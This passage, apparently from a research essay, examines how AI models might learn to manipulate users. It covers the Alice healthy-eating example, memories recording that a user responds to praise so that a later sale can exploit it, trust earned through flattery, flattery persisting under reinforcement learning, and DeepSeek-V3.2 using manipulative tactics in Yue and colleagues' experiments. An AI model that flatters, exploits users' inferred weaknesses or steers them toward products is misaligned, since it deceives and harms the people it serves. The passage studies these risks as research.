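If an assistant remembers its users, a user's state of mind "before the conversation" already includes the effects of earlier conversations. The designer again has to choose between resetting the baseline before each conversation, which lets small changes accumulate, and keeping the first baseline, which can leave the assistant serving wishes the user no longer has.

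Carroll and colleagues' example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily, illustrates both problems. An assistant that maximizes her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her health concerns works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up satisfied with eating habits she had originally asked the assistant to prevent. An assistant that always followed her first request would avoid this, but it would also overrule her if she changed her mind for good reasons.

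The assistant's memory adds another causal path. After selling the laptop, the assistant might record that the user responds well to praise, and use this to sell a monitor a month later. Cutting every path through memory would remove the reward for recording that the user responds to praise, but also the reward for remembering that the user is colorblind. The designer could approve memories of facts the user wants the assistant to keep and exclude inferred weaknesses, though a note such as "prefers encouraging replies" could fit either category.

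Trust is similar. An honest warning may lose the assistant a good rating today but make the user more willing to rely on it later. If trust is treated as delicate, the assistant is not rewarded for earning it. If trust is treated as robust, as loyalty was in the simulated news site, the assistant can be rewarded for building it through either honesty or flattery.

### Manipulation learned from text

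Removing the extra reward for flattery would not stop an assistant that learned to flatter by imitating text. Suppose it flatters in 30% of its replies before reinforcement learning. If flattering and plain replies then receive the same score, the formula of Shapira and colleagues implies that the share stays at 30%. Scoring flattering replies one point lower would reduce the share to about 5% at a training strength of $\beta=2$, but someone would have to recognize the flattery to penalize it.

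An assistant can also receive a manipulative goal after training. A shop might instruct it to steer customers towards certain products, and the assistant could do so using tactics it has already learned. DeepSeek-V3.2 did something similar in Yue and colleagues' experiments, but some of its high-risk tactics became less common both when it was given such a goal and when it was instructed to respect the user's autonomy. Yue and colleagues therefore call for closer study of manipulation that nobody has asked for, and for audits of the instructions companies give their assistants.
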